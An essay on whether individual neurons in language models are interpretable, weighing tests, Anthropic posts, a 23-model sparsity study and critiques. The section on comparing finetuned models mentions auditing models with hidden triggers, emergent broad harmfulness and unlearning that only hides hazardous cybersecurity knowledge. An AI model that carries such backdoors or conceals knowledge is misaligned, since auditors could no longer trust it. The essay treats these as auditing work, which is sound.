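The detection test uses random passages, so even a vague description can do well, as it can in the automated tests of features. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those and on the rest. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, the judge picks out 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron, but also 495 that don't, so only 16% of its picks are correct. Huang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the best-scoring explanations for GPT-2 XL.

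The simulation test is much harder to pass, because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. OpenAI had tried a cruder version on GPT-2 small, using token patterns to explain features. Still, the 73% is a share of the repairable damage, not of the total. If deleting a neuron did 100 units of damage and 80 were repairable, 73% would mean the simulation repaired about 58. The test also covers only strong activations, and it measures how much a neuron's description can repair the damage from deleting that neuron. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons at once, the errors could add up, as they did when Anthropic replaced all the MLP blocks of a small model with features.

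The synthesis test mostly shows that a description covers what activates the neuron most strongly. A description could pass the test even if the neuron also responded, more weakly, to something else.

Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions and that a short description can cover them. Their account still implies that single neurons do not each stand for one readable concept, but they dispute that this makes neurons unusable.

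### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

On 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows Program, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They point out that explanations of neurons usually describe the text that activates them. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w to the residual stream, so it can also be explained by how the rest of the model uses that vector.

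The main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both texts it makes "John" more likely, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs and Transluce's automatic description of it doesn't mention the name. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w, and an analyst who looked only at the positive pole would have missed this effect.

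Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers had doubted this because representations appear to change from layer to layer.

If a neuron mixes unrelated concepts because of superposition, its vector w should show the mixture. In the example of three concepts in two dimensions, the second coordinate has the same value for Arabic script and DNA, so anything that adds to it promotes both. A rate of 1% suggests that this seldom happens in a form that the researchers' tool, the J-lens, can detect, though the tool might miss a concept it can't put into words. An apostle and a password cracker share the name "John", much as "coffee" and "coffin" both begin with "coff". Such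 a neuron is readable, but we can learn little from it about how the model represents either the apostle or the password cracker.

Third, Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which confirms the older view that facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed over many units and still be readable, much like the "Sacramento" answer in Claude 3 Sonnet.

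### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Sparse features had mostly lost to linear probes on practical tasks, so neurons are worth testing the same way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open models based on the texts that activate each neuron, its automatically generated description and what it adds to the output. This method requires no labeled examples and no training of a second network.

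Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Sparse features ranked roughly the same, but neurons can be used without first training a dictionary. In AxBench, features chosen by their descriptions were much worse detectors than features chosen with labels. A method that needs no labels therefore starts at a disadvantage, which makes the neurons' improvement over keyword search more impressive.

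Shone and Dunlap steered a model by adding a neuron's output vector to the model's activations. This changed the model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. In AxBench, prompting beat nearly all trained methods, so matching them is less impressive than it may seem.

The more promising application compares a finetuned model with the original. Each neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the original, so researchers can look for neurons whose behavior changed. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that other researchers had given a hidden trigger, models that became broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. An autoencoder trained on the original model might lack a feature for something the model learned later, and one retrained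 from scratch would have a different list of features.

They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how.

### Twenty-three models

Goodfire's figure for weak activations comes from one model. Five days after the two Anthropic posts, an anonymous group published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which tests 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test fixes the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measures how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

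In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many on each token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
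| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Which of the two trends matters depends on the purpose. The falling share fits Cammarata's view that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to describe one at a time. The number matters more for following how a model processed a token. In the largest Gemma 3 model, it is about 4,600 neurons in each of 62 layers. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 features active on an average token at the layer it described, though reconstructing from so few features usually increases loss by more than 2.9%. Sparse features therefore give a much shorter list of active units than neurons do, at least in dense models.

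Goodfire's own model looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. By inneratom-ai's calculation, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. In a layer with 320 surviving expert neurons, 18% is about 830 neurons in total. Keeping 12% is enough if all the neurons are ranked together and the weakest are removed.

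The group also questions how selective the experts' neurons are. If the router sends one expert mostly tokens about chemistry, that expert's neurons will look like chemistry neurons, even if they would respond to many other things that the router never sends them. To test this in two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and notes that that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

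None of this measures whether people can read the neurons. The group plans a separate labeling study to test Cammarata's 90%.

### One meaning, by whose standard

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and repeated the one-layer autoencoder experiment in 2023, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

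Cammarata counts the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" as having one main job with offshoots, because each step from the letters to the phrase makes sense. A stricter judge could count two meanings, a spelling and an idea. Cammarata writes that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings", because the network treats those meanings as similar. But if similarity to the network is enough, hardly any neuron could count as polysemantic, since whatever led the network to combine two things could always be cited as what they have in common.

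A long description can also make almost anything look like one thing. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works out better than the expensive alternative. This may well be a real unit, and he says neurons for such social cues are among the most common he has found. But a phrase with so many parts could describe either a single concept or the overlap between several examples that someone happened to see. We can tell which by using the description to predict activations on new passages, including some that contain only the bargain or only the righteousness.

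Nanda's other objection is about completeness. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, labeling them all would not show what combinations of neurons do. The Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a deliberately absurd example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. Tracing circuits is a partial answer, since it follows the combinations that matter for one output, but nobody can trace every output in advance.

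Cammarata expects the whole network to be easier to understand than a selected part of it, because each explanation limits what the neighboring ones can be, as in a crossword. This is plausible if the explanations are right, but if a tenth of them are slightly wrong, the errors may spread to neighboring ones.

The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the test of an explanation is whether it holds on unfamiliar inputs, and asks which documents Goodfire used. The post suggests testing on gibberish, tokens known to make models misbehave, jailbreaks, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes as a minimum that an explanation of a neuron should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn from reading the prompt. The concern is reasonable, because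 Anthropic's sparse features had already failed on an unusual input, the scrambled request for malware.

### Who produced the evidence

Apart from Transluce's paper, none of the new work in favor of neurons has been peer-reviewed. Cammarata's essay, Goodfire's paper and the two Anthropic posts appeared on the websites of their authors' organizations, and the study of 23 models that qualifies them is a post by an anonymous group with no earlier publications on the same site. All of it came out within seven weeks, so others have had little time to repeat the experiments.

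Goodfire also sells interpretability, and IBTimes UK reports that investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February. The company gains if people believe that networks can be understood, but less obviously from the specific claim about neurons. The essay contradicts what the company had earlier told the public. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, presents sparse autoencoders as a breakthrough in resolving superposition. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent audits of the 90%, which outsiders can carry out because the models are open.

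### What readable neurons would mean for sparse features

Suppose first that Cammarata is broadly right that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. The claim that no readable units can be recovered from a trained network would then be wrong for a simpler reason than the one sparse autoencoders provided. Neurons are part of the network, so they don't change with an autoencoder's dictionary size or random seed, and there is no reconstruction error to explain. They would meet the demand for units that belong to the network better than features have.

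The dictionaries would still be accurate, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature would still respond to the bridge in Greek and Chinese. But the network would deserve more of the credit for the readable structure, and the autoencoder less, and the features would look less impressive next to neurons. The earlier comparisons of features with neurons, in the one-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet, used the tools available then. Neurons might do much better when examined by agents that can decode web addresses, translate Bengali and look at a neuron's output as well as its input, so researchers would have to measure the gap again.

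Sparse features would still have some uses. They describe a layer with far fewer active units, and they can capture concepts that several layers build up together in the residual stream, as well as what the attention blocks write there. But these reasons for using them concern convenience and scope, and are weaker than the original reason, which was that nobody could read the network without a dictionary.

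If Nanda is right that the standard is too loose, many neurons that pass as having one job actually have several, and the old case for dictionaries survives. But features would have to meet the stricter standard too, because researchers usually label them from their strongest examples as well and defend the labels with the same argument that weak activations don't matter. Responses to other bridges would count against the Golden Gate Bridge feature, just as the response to a MAGA hat would count against the Trump neuron. The Arabic script feature is mostly wrong where it is barely active, one "coffee" feature in Llama responds to coffins, and the feature for words that start with S isn't active on "short".

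A defender of sparse features can't easily accept the lenient standard for features and reject it for neurons. The only comparison that avoids this problem applies one standard to both. The same agents would describe neurons, features and random directions from one model without knowing which was which, and the researchers would test the descriptions on passages chosen to be difficult. Jermyn's blind rating in 2023 came closest, but it used one rater and a model with 512 neurons, and it included no random directions.
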